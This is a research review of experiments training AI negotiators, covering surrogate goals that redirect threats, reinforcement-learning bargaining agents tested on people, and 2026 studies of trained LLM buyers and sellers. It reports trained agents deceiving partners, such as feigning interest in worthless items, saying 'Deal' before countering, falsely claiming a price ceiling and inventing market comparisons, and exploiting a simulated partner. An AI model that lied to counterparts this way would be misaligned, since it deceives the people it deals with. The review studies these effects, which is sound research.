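Fine-tuning has to reproduce how often the original model gives in to threats, as well as its style of answer. If the original model gives in to an ordinary threat in 2 of 10 attempts, the training examples for the matching threat to burn money should show the same rate. When the examples came from another source that gave in more often, the researchers discarded some of them to match the original rate. In two of the three versions of the training data, the answers never mentioned burning money because they were originally answers to ordinary threats. The researchers thought this might confuse the model, but the training worked well.

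### The test on 101 scenarios

The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then checked them all by hand and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the ending, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, to burn the same amount of its own money, or to do something pointless at the same cost. One pointless threat in the experiment was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether to give in, and the researchers normally collected 20 decisions for each threat.

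The researchers first had to change how the models responded to ordinary threats. Some models seemed never to give in, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to severe and credible threats and to ignore silly ones. The behaviour they then tried to preserve came partly from these instructions, so it is weak evidence of how models respond to threats by default.

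For each scenario, the researchers compared the chance of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change with the chance of giving in to the burning threat after it:

error = (chance after, burning threat − chance before, ordinary threat)²

They averaged this over the scenarios. If the chance rises from 50% to 60%, the error is 0.01. An average error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

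With only 20 decisions for each threat, chance alone would produce some error. Two models that both give in exactly half the time would show an average squared error of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so the corrected error can fall slightly below zero when two models match very closely.

The table summarises the results. The three-step column covers both versions of that method.

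| Test | Prompt | End-to-end fine-tuning | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burning threats get the same response as ordinary ones | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
| Responses to ordinary threats stay the same | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| No increase in giving in to pointless threats | Depends on the model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money may burn without a threat | Just over 5 points | About 9 points | 1 to 5 points |
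| Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests | Large drop for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The evidence that fine-tuning and the three-step method beat the prompt is stronger than the evidence that either beats the other. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32. With the ordinary three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. The researchers therefore have no clean comparison of the two methods on the same model.

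GPT-3.5 also did better after training on its own answers than after training on GPT-4's. Bergemann and colleagues got large changes by training small models to copy a stronger negotiator. But the aim here was to keep the model's existing behaviour and extend it to a new kind of threat, so its own answers were the natural examples to use.

### Side effects

An agent that cares about money being burned might try to prevent this even when nobody is making a threat. It could, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but money might burn, either by accident or because someone planned to burn it.

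The three-step method changed behaviour least, which is the main reason the researchers preferred it overall. The 9-point change after fine-tuning may not be due to the training alone, because the fine-tuned models were also given the surrogate-goal prompt in this test. That prompt changed behaviour by just over 5 points without training, and by more than 10 when the models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers considered a change of that size unacceptable for most uses.

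The prompt also caused problems in unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on the standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on those answers.

These models are now old. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from November 2023, Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024, and the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024. A current model may follow the simple prompt much more precisely, which would weaken the case for the more elaborate methods.

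Newer models may still struggle to see when a surrogate goal would be useful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni reports from experience that current models mostly reason poorly about surrogate goals and related ideas, even with a lot of background material. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes early tests of whether models make commitments that would rule out such arrangements later, but says a lack of staff is limiting the work.

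### From matching responses to real bargaining

The experiment tested whether two kinds of threat get the same response in a single decision. No second agent chose which threat to make, and the parties didn't exchange offers, so the results can't show whether surrogate goals would raise deal rates or joint surplus, or whether real opponents would make fewer harmful threats. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat, which would be a more direct test.

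The error measure also ignores the direction of a mismatch. An agent that gives in to burning threats 5 points too often gets the same score as one that gives in 5 points too rarely. Giving in too often makes the agent a slightly easier target for extortion, but giving in too rarely gives the rival a reason to return to the adverts, which defeats the purpose.

Real disputes may also lack a clear matching response. A business could answer attack adverts by running positive ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when the rival burns money. The researchers raise this problem, as well as the problem of threats that would draw in a third party. Detection was also easy in their setup, because the detector only had to recognise a threat to burn banknotes. Baumann expects that telling threats from ordinary trade would be hard for an agent in general. For example, a buyer who says "lower the price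 or I'll go elsewhere" may be making a threat or just trading.

### What the threatener has to believe

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. If the rival thinks the agent is pretending to care about burned money, it will threaten the adverts instead. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent still responds to ordinary threats as before. In the experiment, both fine-tuning and the three-step method left those responses unchanged.

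But the lack of side effects could make the goal harder to believe. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people often infer what others value from what they do. An agent that ignores burning money except under threat gives them almost no evidence that it cares about the money. It could show that it cares by spending resources to protect money, but its owner would lose those resources. Baumann's preferred solution is to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect. For the three-step method, the rival would need to see the instructions and trust that the agent was actually using them.

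The threatener must also prefer the harmless threat. Suppose the rival can buy $100 worth of adverts for $60 through a friend at an advertising agency. Burning $100 is then the more expensive threat, and the business may not know about the discount. DiGiovanni describes adjusting for such problems with a cost ratio, α. The agent responds to a burning threat as it would to an equally credible ordinary threat that costs the threatener α times as much. The experiment used equal amounts, so α was 1. At α = 2, the agent would treat a threat to burn $50 like a threat to buy $100 worth of adverts, and the rival would prefer the burning threat.

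However, a higher ratio makes extortion easier for everyone, including rivals without a discount. Baumann therefore sees a trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position. Without hidden information or doubt about the agent's goal, a ratio just above 1 would be enough.

### Bargaining harder because conflict is safer

The formal version of the idea is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the bargaining that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used without it. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for people who bargain through representatives.

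*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve and both suffer if neither swerves. In the example, the players first sign a binding agreement that changes the payoffs.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
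| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the best reply to every move is the same as before, and no outcome is worse for either player. If both dare, for instance, a lottery gives them a 5/12 chance of the original crash and a 7/12 chance of the result when both swerve. The other improvements come from payments between the players and an extra option that one of them would normally never use.

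This improvement is safe only if people play the new game as they would have played the old one. They may not, because a less damaging crash makes daring less risky. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. If two players would have swerved without the agreement but dared every time with it, each would get −2 instead of 3.

DiGiovanni quotes a related reservation from Oesterheld about surrogate goals. Someone who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the system, because they expect conflict to be less harmful. The business in the advert example could likewise choose an agent that refuses more threats. Rivals who foresaw this would have less reason to switch to burning money. DiGiovanni therefore notes an argument for adopting the surrogate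 goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent deciding how hard to bargain already cares about the threats it will face.

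## Early reinforcement learning tested on human negotiators

Most experiments on training negotiators have models negotiate with other models. Between 2017 and 2023, though, several groups trained agents with reinforcement learning and then had them negotiate with people. These studies provide rare evidence of how people respond to an agent trained to win.

Nearly all of these agents were small neural networks that learned English from a few thousand negotiation transcripts, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would bargain. The training set-up is more relevant because later researchers have kept using it. Training an agent against a simulated partner and rewarding it for its own points made it better at closing deals with that partner but worse at closing them with people. Changing the reward or training against a tougher partner reversed much of this decline.

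### Training against a frozen copy

Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate their human dialogues from Deal or No Deal. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They made two copies of it and froze one. The other played 4,086 games against the frozen copy and earned a reward equal to its own points.

After each game, the words the agent had used became more probable if it had beaten its average score so far, and less probable if it had fallen short. This adjustment gave the most weight to words near the end of the game.

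Lewis and colleagues also tested a form of planning. Before sending a message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. The agent simulated both sides, so the simulated partner also behaved like the imitation model.

The table shows how each version did with the frozen copy and with people. Scores are out of 10, with the agent's listed first, and failed games count as zero. The Pareto columns give the share of agreements that were Pareto optimal.

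| Agent | Agreement, copy | Scores, copy | Pareto, copy | Agreement, people | Scores, people | Pareto, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 87.9% | 5.4 and 5.5 | 49.6% | 76.5% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 66.2% |
| Reward | 89.9% | 7.1 and 4.2 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 69.1% |
| Planning | 92.9% | 7.3 and 5.1 | 63.7% | 72.1% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 78.3% |
| Reward and planning | 94.4% | 8.3 and 4.2 | 74.8% | 57.2% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 82.4% |

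The version with both reward and planning did best against the copy on every measure except the partner's score. Its joint score was 12.5, compared with 10.9 for the imitation model. With people, it deadlocked in more than 40% of games, and its joint score was 8.8, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model.

The reinforcement-learning model's deals with people were worth about 15 points jointly, compared with about 14 for the imitation model's, and were more often Pareto optimal. But across all its games with people, including those that ended without a deal, only 47% produced a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with 51% for the imitation model.

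Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people holds only for completed deals, in which the rewarded agent without planning averaged 6.4 points and the imitation model 6.2. With failed negotiations included, the rewarded agent averaged 4.3 and the imitation model 4.7, so the rewarded agent did worse even on the score it was trained to maximize. Planning without reinforcement learning gave the agent its highest average across all negotiations, 5.2.

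The rewarded agents wouldn't compromise, and many people walked away with zero points rather than give in. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen copy. Sometimes they opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. They also feigned interest in worthless items so that they could later "concede" them.

That preference may depend on the setting. Lewis and colleagues told participants that their partner was human, and people might treat a stubborn machine differently. The stakes were also tiny. When collecting the original dialogues, they paid $0.15 per conversation and a $0.05 bonus for the maximum score. On those terms, a participant would lose no money by refusing a mediocre deal.

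### Language drift

Reinforcement learning also damaged the agents' English. The same weights determined what an agent asked for and how it phrased the request, and the reward reinforced whatever words came before a high score. If an odd string of words got the partner to agree, the agent learned to produce it. This departure from human language is called language drift.

Lewis and colleagues tried to keep the agent's wording close to human language in two ways. They froze one copy of the model to serve as the agent's partner, so that the partner kept responding as it had after training on human dialogues. They also gave the agent one supervised update on human transcripts after every four reinforcement learning updates.

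The researchers measured drift with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step when it predicts human text. Higher perplexity means the model predicts human language less well. Reinforcement learning raised it modestly, from 5.47 to 5.86.

The defences didn't always work. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a similar agent in the same game, also with one supervised update for every four rewarded ones. By the end of training, the agent used only five different messages in the whole test. It had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. In one game, it asked for them three times in almost identical words, until a partner that valued the hat at 6 points settled for four books worth 4 points in total.

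Zhao and colleagues addressed this by separating deciding what to say from choosing the words. One part of their network chooses a code of ten slots, each with 20 possible values, and a second part turns the code into a sentence. Both parts learn from human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then adjusts only the first part. The table compares the two approaches before and after reinforcement learning.

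| | Reward applied to words | Reward applied to codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 5.23 → 8.23 | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| Different messages used | 109 → 5 | 58 → 202 |
| Agent's average score | 3.75 → 7.61 | 2.65 → 7.27 |
| Agreement | 59% → 86% | 41% → 87% |

The agent that chose codes scored almost as well, and its English deteriorated much less. It also used a wider range of tactics, such as asking what the partner wanted. Yarats and Lewis (2017) had earlier separated the two decisions in a similar way in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, using 50 learned message types. Only 1% of their agent's dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for an agent trained word by word. People also rated its language slightly higher, at 3.60 out of 5 against 3.52.

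### Fluent agents still deadlock

Zhao and colleagues tested their agent only on a simulated partner, so their 87% agreement rate can't show whether better language would have kept people negotiating. An earlier experiment suggests it wouldn't have helped much.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared agents that learned word by word with agents that chose among a few basic moves, such as proposing a division or insisting on the last offer. A separate program turned each move into a sentence by adapting one from a human transcript. They trained both kinds by imitation and then, without further supervised updates, rewarded some for their own points and others for equal scores. The table shows how often each agent reached agreement with people in Deal or No Deal. Pairs of people agreed in 78% of games.

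| | Imitation | Reward for own points | Reward for equal scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent learning word by word | 70% | 33% | 79% |
| Agent choosing moves | 67% | 38% | 77% |

Choosing moves did make the self-interested agent seem more human. People rated it 2.8 out of 5 for reasonable human behaviour, compared with 1.7 for the word-by-word version. But its agreement rate was only five percentage points higher. In a second game, about prices on Craigslist, agents that chose moves reached deals with people 84% of the time after imitation training and 22% after training that rewarded their own gains. So language drift made these agents seem less human, but stubborn bargaining caused most of the failures to reach a deal.

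The failures also lowered the agents' own scores. In Deal or No Deal, the word-by-word agent rewarded for its own points averaged 2.9 points when negotiating with people, while the imitation model averaged 4.7.

He and colleagues included a 1-point penalty for ending without a deal. This could teach an agent to compromise only if stubbornness led to failed deals during training, and it rarely did. They observed that the simulated partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

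### A partner that accepted almost anything

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) centres its diagnosis on this. About 80% of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so a model that imitates them learns to reach agreement almost regardless of the terms. An agent trained against that model can demand nearly everything and get it, so it never learns what it loses when a partner walks away.

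In one example, the only hat was worth 7 points to the simulated partner, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The trained agent asked for the hat and all three balls. The partner said "deal", took two books and scored zero.

When Chawla and colleagues paired two agents trained this way, the agents repeated their demands until time ran out. One such game had a book, two hats and two balls. The pair of hats was worth 6 points to the first agent and the pair of balls 2. These values were reversed for the second agent, and the book was worth 2 to each. If the first agent had taken the hats and the second the balls, each would have had 6 points, with only the book left to settle. Instead, both kept asking for the book and scored zero.

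The human dialogues that the imitation model learned from contained plenty of refusals, but the model did not learn to walk away for good when a partner would not concede. Chawla and colleagues tried to teach the agent to compromise in two ways, by rewarding it for fair outcomes and by training it against a partner that was harder to exploit.

### The Fehr–Schmidt reward

The fairness reward comes from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people don't behave as if they care only about their own gains:

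reward = own points − a × (points behind the partner) − b × (points ahead of the partner)

In any deal, at least one of the two gaps is zero. When a and b are both zero, the reward is the agent's own gain. Chawla and colleagues set both a and b to 0.75 for their fair agents.

Suppose a fair agent gets 8 points and its partner gets 2. The agent loses 0.75 for each of the 6 points it is ahead, so its reward is 8 − 0.75 × 6 = 3.5. An even 6–6 split would give it a reward of 6, so it prefers that split. A selfish agent, whose reward is just its own points, prefers the first deal.

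The formula has two drawbacks for conciliatory bargaining. First, it favours rejecting some agreements that would leave both sides better off than no deal. If the fair agent gets 2 points and its partner gets 8, the agent's reward is 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5, which is worse than the zero it gets for no deal. Second, it can favour a wasteful deal. If the agent gets 7 points and its partner gets 9, the agent's reward is 7 − 0.75 × 2 = 5.5, less than the 6 it gets for an even 6–6 split, although both players score more in the 7–9 deal. A reward based on the joint total would be higher for the 7–9 deal, at 16 compared with 12.

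### Six agents and 583 conversations

Chawla and colleagues trained six agents by combining two rewards with three training partners. They first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the imitation model. Then they trained four more, two selfish and two fair, against frozen copies of the first two. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a walkaway and gave both sides zero points. All six started from the imitation model and trained for almost 16,000 conversations.

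Each agent then negotiated with 90 to 103 people, and nobody took part twice. The table shows average points with walkaways counted as zero, except in the last column. The fourth row is the standard set-up that Lewis and colleagues used.

| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways | Joint points per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 12.35 |
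| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 12.67 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 12.01 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 12.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 13.39 |

The fair reward cut walkaways to 5–6% regardless of the agent's training partner. For the selfish agents, the training partner made a large difference. The one trained against another selfish agent had half as many walkaways as the standard agent and the highest joint score of all six. Most of the gain went to its human partners, who scored 6.18 points instead of 4.70.

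Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the agent's experience in training. An agent that meets an uncompromising partner gets zero whenever neither side gives way, so even a purely selfish reward teaches it to make concessions. Consistent with this explanation, the selfish agent trained against a fair one, which was easy to exploit, had the most walkaways with people.

The statistical support is stronger for some of these differences than for others:

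- **Walkaways.** The effect of the training partner depended on the reward, and this interaction was highly significant (p < 0.0001). Among the selfish agents the partner mattered (p = 0.02), while among the fair ones it made no significant difference.
- **Joint points.** Taken together, the three fair agents produced more than the three selfish ones, 11.67 against 10.72 (p = 0.02).
- **People's points.** People earned more with fair agents, 5.73 against 5.16 (p = 0.03), but this also depended on the training partner (p = 0.005).
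- **Agents' points.** There were no significant differences among the six. In completed deals alone, the selfish agents earned more, 6.79 against 6.28 (p = 0.03).

Chawla and colleagues don't report a direct test of the most striking comparison, 12.09 joint points against 10.28. The standard errors they give imply a gap of about 2.3 standard errors, which would be statistically significant by the usual standard if this were the only planned comparison. The gap between 12.09 and the best fair agent's 11.91 could easily be due to chance. The results therefore support a tougher training partner as a remedy for selfish agents, but they don't show that it works better than a fair reward.

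Each combination of reward and partner also had only one trained agent. The tests allow for differences between people but not between training runs, and a second run with the same combination might have produced a different agent.

The walkaway rates aren't directly comparable with the agreement rates Lewis and colleagues report. In nearly 30% of conversations, the person and the agent entered different divisions at the end, usually because one of them made a mistake. Chawla and colleagues read those conversations and recorded the deal the two had made, discarding the few unclear cases, whereas Lewis and colleagues scored mismatches as failures. This correction may account for some of the improvement from 67.3% agreement in 2017 to 80.2% for the same kind of agent in 2023.

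People were more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agent more after negotiating with a fair one (p < 0.0001 for both), an advantage that the points don't measure. This could matter when the same parties negotiate again, though everyone in this experiment negotiated only once.

In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) later built fairness into an agent that sells used cars and draws its candidate offers from GPT-3.5. It produced more equal deals than the systems they compared it with, and people rated its negotiation quality higher.

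### Retraining or removing the partner

A frozen selfish partner is tougher than an imitation model, but it can't learn from what the agent does. Chawla and colleagues tried training an agent against a variety of partners and found the process unstable. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a way to update the partner during training. When the agent did something to which the partner model assigned low probability, an expert took over the partner's side and finished the game. The partner then trained on the expert's replies. If the agent kept repeating the same unfair demand, the partner could learn to refuse or leave.

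The expert was a model trained on the full set of human dialogues, while the agents and their training partners were initially trained on a less varied subset. In tests with 101 people, the new agent scored lower on average than its human partners, but the gap was smaller than for an agent trained with interleaved supervised updates. The new agent also reached Pareto-optimal deals more often than an agent trained on reward alone.

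Kwon and colleagues judged their agents partly by the gap between the agent's score and its partner's, so taking more from the partner counted as part of success. In games against the expert, their agent reached the highest possible joint score 4% of the time, compared with 7% for plain imitation. They also tried adding a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals to the reward. The agent then reached agreement more often, but a smaller share of its agreements were Pareto optimal. They suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gave the agent too little to learn from.

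In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) removed the simulated partner from training. They used GPT-2, an early language model that had already learned English from far more text than the recorded Craigslist negotiations contained. They trained a second network on those negotiations to predict how much reward a reply would eventually bring. The reward is 10 points for a sale at the full list price and −20 for a rejected offer. In a live negotiation, GPT-2 drafts five replies, the system pairs each with five possible prices, and the second network scores all 25 combinations.

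This kept the agent from learning to exploit a simulated buyer, because it didn't interact with one until the test. Against five automated buyers, the best version closed 88.7% of sales, compared with 32.9% for GPT-2 trained only to imitate. The imitation model could write fluent messages but handled prices poorly. In one conversation, a would-be tenant proposed a rent of $3,000, and the model, playing the landlord, countered with $2,200.

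Verma and colleagues also had 16 people negotiate with their agent, but report only how fluent, coherent, relevant and human-like people found it. Their evidence on deal rates comes entirely from automated buyers, the kind of partner that made the agents of Lewis and colleagues look so successful.

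## Rewarding language models for their own gains

Lewis, He, Chawla and their colleagues rewarded agents for their own points. The agents learned to exploit partners that gave in, then deadlocked with people who didn't. Current language models can already converse and haggle without such training, so the same kind of reward might affect them differently.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rewarding models for their own gains raised deal rates when the untrained model was losing feasible deals through mistakes, such as offering more than its limit. It lowered deal rates when the model already closed nearly every deal and could earn more by holding out.

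### A buyer trained on Amazon products

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to buy products from a frozen copy of itself. They took prices for 930 Amazon products, kept 128 products for testing and allowed six rounds per negotiation. If the two sides agreed, the buyer's reward was

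reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A failed negotiation earned 0. If the buyer broke the required format or offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended at once with a reward of −1. A program can check all of this, which is what "verifiable" in the title means.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, said that $56 was its maximum and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought at $30, for a reward of 0.79. It also falsely told the seller that it could go no higher than $30.

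Training consisted of 60 updates, and the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open much lower. The untrained model had usually opened close to its budget.
2. Between updates 12 and 20, it opened so low that the seller kept walking away. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and the average reward stalled because a few very cheap purchases only made up for the failures.
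3. Between updates 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered.
4. From update 30 onwards, opening offers fell again, but the deal rate held at about 90%.

So an own-gain reward can correct deadlock by itself if the partner is willing to leave. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to advanced persuasion. But the buyer faced the same frozen seller in all roughly 30,000 training negotiations, and it may instead have learned what makes that particular seller give way.

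A test with GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the buyer had never bargained with, helps separate the two explanations. The table gives deal rates and average rewards, with failures and penalties included. Only the first model listed was trained.

| Buyer | Deal rate, training seller | Reward | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 seller | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 0.77 | 75.0% | 0.41 |
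| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 0.01 | 60.5% | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 91.8% | 0.40 | 91.4% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 91.8% | 0.32 | 92.6% | 0.12 |
| Kimi-K2 with reasoning | 91.2% | 0.34 | 90.6% | 0.11 |

GPT-5.4 was a harder seller for every buyer. The untrained reasoning models settled for worse prices and still closed more than 90% of deals. The trained buyer earned over twice as much as any of them, but its deal rate dropped by 17 percentage points. Some of its skill carried over to the new seller, but so did its habit of holding out, which more often ended without a deal against GPT-5.4.

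Even the rise from 60.5% to 75.0% is less encouraging than it looks. With GPT-5.4, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 32.4% of negotiations, which ended the negotiation each time. If both rates cover the same negotiations, only about 7% failed for any other reason. The trained buyer never exceeded its budget, but it failed in 25% of negotiations, nearly always because the two sides couldn't agree, so such deadlocks more than tripled. But with the training seller, failures other than budget breaches fell from about 16% to 8%.

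Liu, Chen and colleagues report only the buyer's gain. The seller's can be estimated for the training seller, because every sale within both limits realises the whole surplus. Suppose there are 100 sales with a surplus of $10 each. Before training, the pair would realise $734, with $176 for the buyer and $559 for the seller. Afterwards, they would realise $920, with $771 for the buyer and $149 for the seller. The joint surplus rises by a quarter while the seller loses almost three quarters of its gain. (The real total could differ if the failed sales were mostly those with little to gain.)

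The trained buyer also did better with hostile sellers. When the researchers told the training seller to be insulting and threatening, the trained buyer closed 73% of deals, compared with 35% before training and 64% for GPT-5.4. With a seller told to refuse almost everything, the rates were 40%, 1% and 7%, respectively. Both hostile sellers were the training seller with an extra paragraph in its prompt, so the buyer had already trained against the underlying model, and these results may not show that it learned to handle conflict in general.

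### A seller with several buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) then trained the same base model to sell a product to one of three buyers. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, and the buyers couldn't see each other's conversations. One buyer could always afford the list price, while the other two could pay at most 80% and 55% of it. All three were frozen copies of the buyer from the first experiment, so the seller practised on hard bargainers.

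The reward is the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captures. It is 0 if there is no sale, and −1 if the seller offers to sell below cost or breaks the format.

In this market, the choice of buyer affects the joint surplus. In one test, a stroller organiser cost the seller $18.75, and the three buyers could pay up to $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the third buyer would create a surplus of $19.62, and a sale to the second only $7.08. The trained seller tried all three and sold to the third at $32.50.

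The researchers also tested the seller in an altered market with five buyers from three different stages of training, nine messages and random budgets. These buyers also chose their own opening offers, whereas buyers in the training market had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price. "Top buyer" is the share of sales that went to the buyer with the highest budget.

| Seller | Deal rate, training market | Top buyer | Deal rate, altered market | Top buyer |
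| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 82.8% | 99.5% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 35.5% | 57.1% | 73.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 68.0% | 38.2% | 95.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 65.3% | 42.9% | 91.8% | 69.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 with reasoning | 63.8% | 48.4% | 96.0% | 58.0% |

Training more than doubled the seller's deal rate in the market used for training. In the altered market, the trained seller closed far fewer deals than the larger models and slightly fewer than the untrained seller, though the difference from the untrained seller could be chance. The trained seller still had the highest average reward, 0.54 against 0.40 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning, because it captured 77% of the gap between cost and list price in the sales it made.

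As with the buyer, training changed why the seller's negotiations failed, which the deal rate doesn't show. In the altered market, the untrained seller offered to sell below cost in 7.5% of negotiations, and about 19% failed for other reasons. The trained seller never offered to sell below cost, but 29% of its negotiations ended without a sale. Kimi-K2.6 closed a sale in 96% of negotiations, so a good sale was almost always possible.

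Liu, Chen and colleagues don't report the buyers' gains, but multiplying the two columns for each market gives a rough substitute, the share of all negotiations that ended in a sale to the highest-budget buyer. In the training market, training raised this share from 20% to 82%, so the joint surplus almost certainly rose a great deal. In the altered market, training raised it from 42% to 50%, but GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 63% with no such training. That model may well have created more joint surplus than the trained seller, although with five random budgets, a sale to the second-highest-budget buyer sometimes creates nearly as much surplus as a sale to the highest.

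### SocialRL

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that ordinary assistants often give up their user's position at the first sign of resistance. They designed a training method, SocialRL, to correct this, and trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on six tasks: Deal or No Deal, dividing camping supplies, a Craigslist sale, a job offer, a marketplace purchase and scheduling a meeting. Every reward depends only on the trained side's result.

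For the first two tasks and the job offer, an S-shaped curve converts the agent's result into a reward between 0 and 1. In the two division games, the curve is steepest at the best score the agent could get from a deal that is Pareto optimal and envy-free, meaning neither player would rather have the other's items. For Ana, with her two hats and two balls, that score is 8 points. The curve gives her a reward of about 0.23 for 5 points, 0.68 for 8 and 0.85 for 9. The fair deal only sets where the curve is steepest, so she still gets a higher reward by taking 9 points and leaving Ben with 4.

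The curve also makes risking a deadlock more attractive. Suppose Ana can accept the even split for 5 points or hold out, with equal chances of getting 8 points and getting nothing. Holding out is worth 4 points on average, so she would get more points by accepting. But holding out has an average reward of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for accepting.

Training raised the average reward across the six tasks from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.1's. Hua and colleagues describe the change common to the tasks as making agreement conditional on the user's interests. Before training, the marketplace buyer opened at 96% of its limit on average and revealed the limit or a budget constraint in 62% of its opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed either. On Craigslist, the trained buyer also invented market comparisons to support its low offers.

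The studies give before-and-after deal rates for only two tasks, and in both the "before" model had already had some training. In Deal or No Deal, failures to reach a deal fell from 4.5% in a version trained by imitation to 0.5% after reinforcement learning. The imitation version tended to get stuck in loops, so much of this improvement may again come from removing errors.

In the scheduling task, 74% of negotiations produced a meeting, compared with 92% for a model trained on the marketplace task. This is because the reward is zero both for the user's worst available time slot and for no meeting, so the agent loses nothing by refusing that slot. Meetings in the worst slot fell from about 55% of negotiations to 9%, while meetings in the best slot rose from 16% to 38%. If the user would rather meet at a bad time than not at all, some of those refusals were mistakes that the reward didn't penalize.

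None of the tasks has a joint measure, but the marketplace results limit what the joint outcome could have been. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.84, and no deal can earn more than 1, so at least 84% of negotiations must have closed. The sellers can't have received more than 16% of the available surplus on average.

### *Used Car Salesbots?*

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured both sides' gains. In their game, two models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and salt. Each round, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal is always possible and every failure to trade is a deadlock. Depending on the condition, each side knows either the other's exact limit or only the range it comes from.

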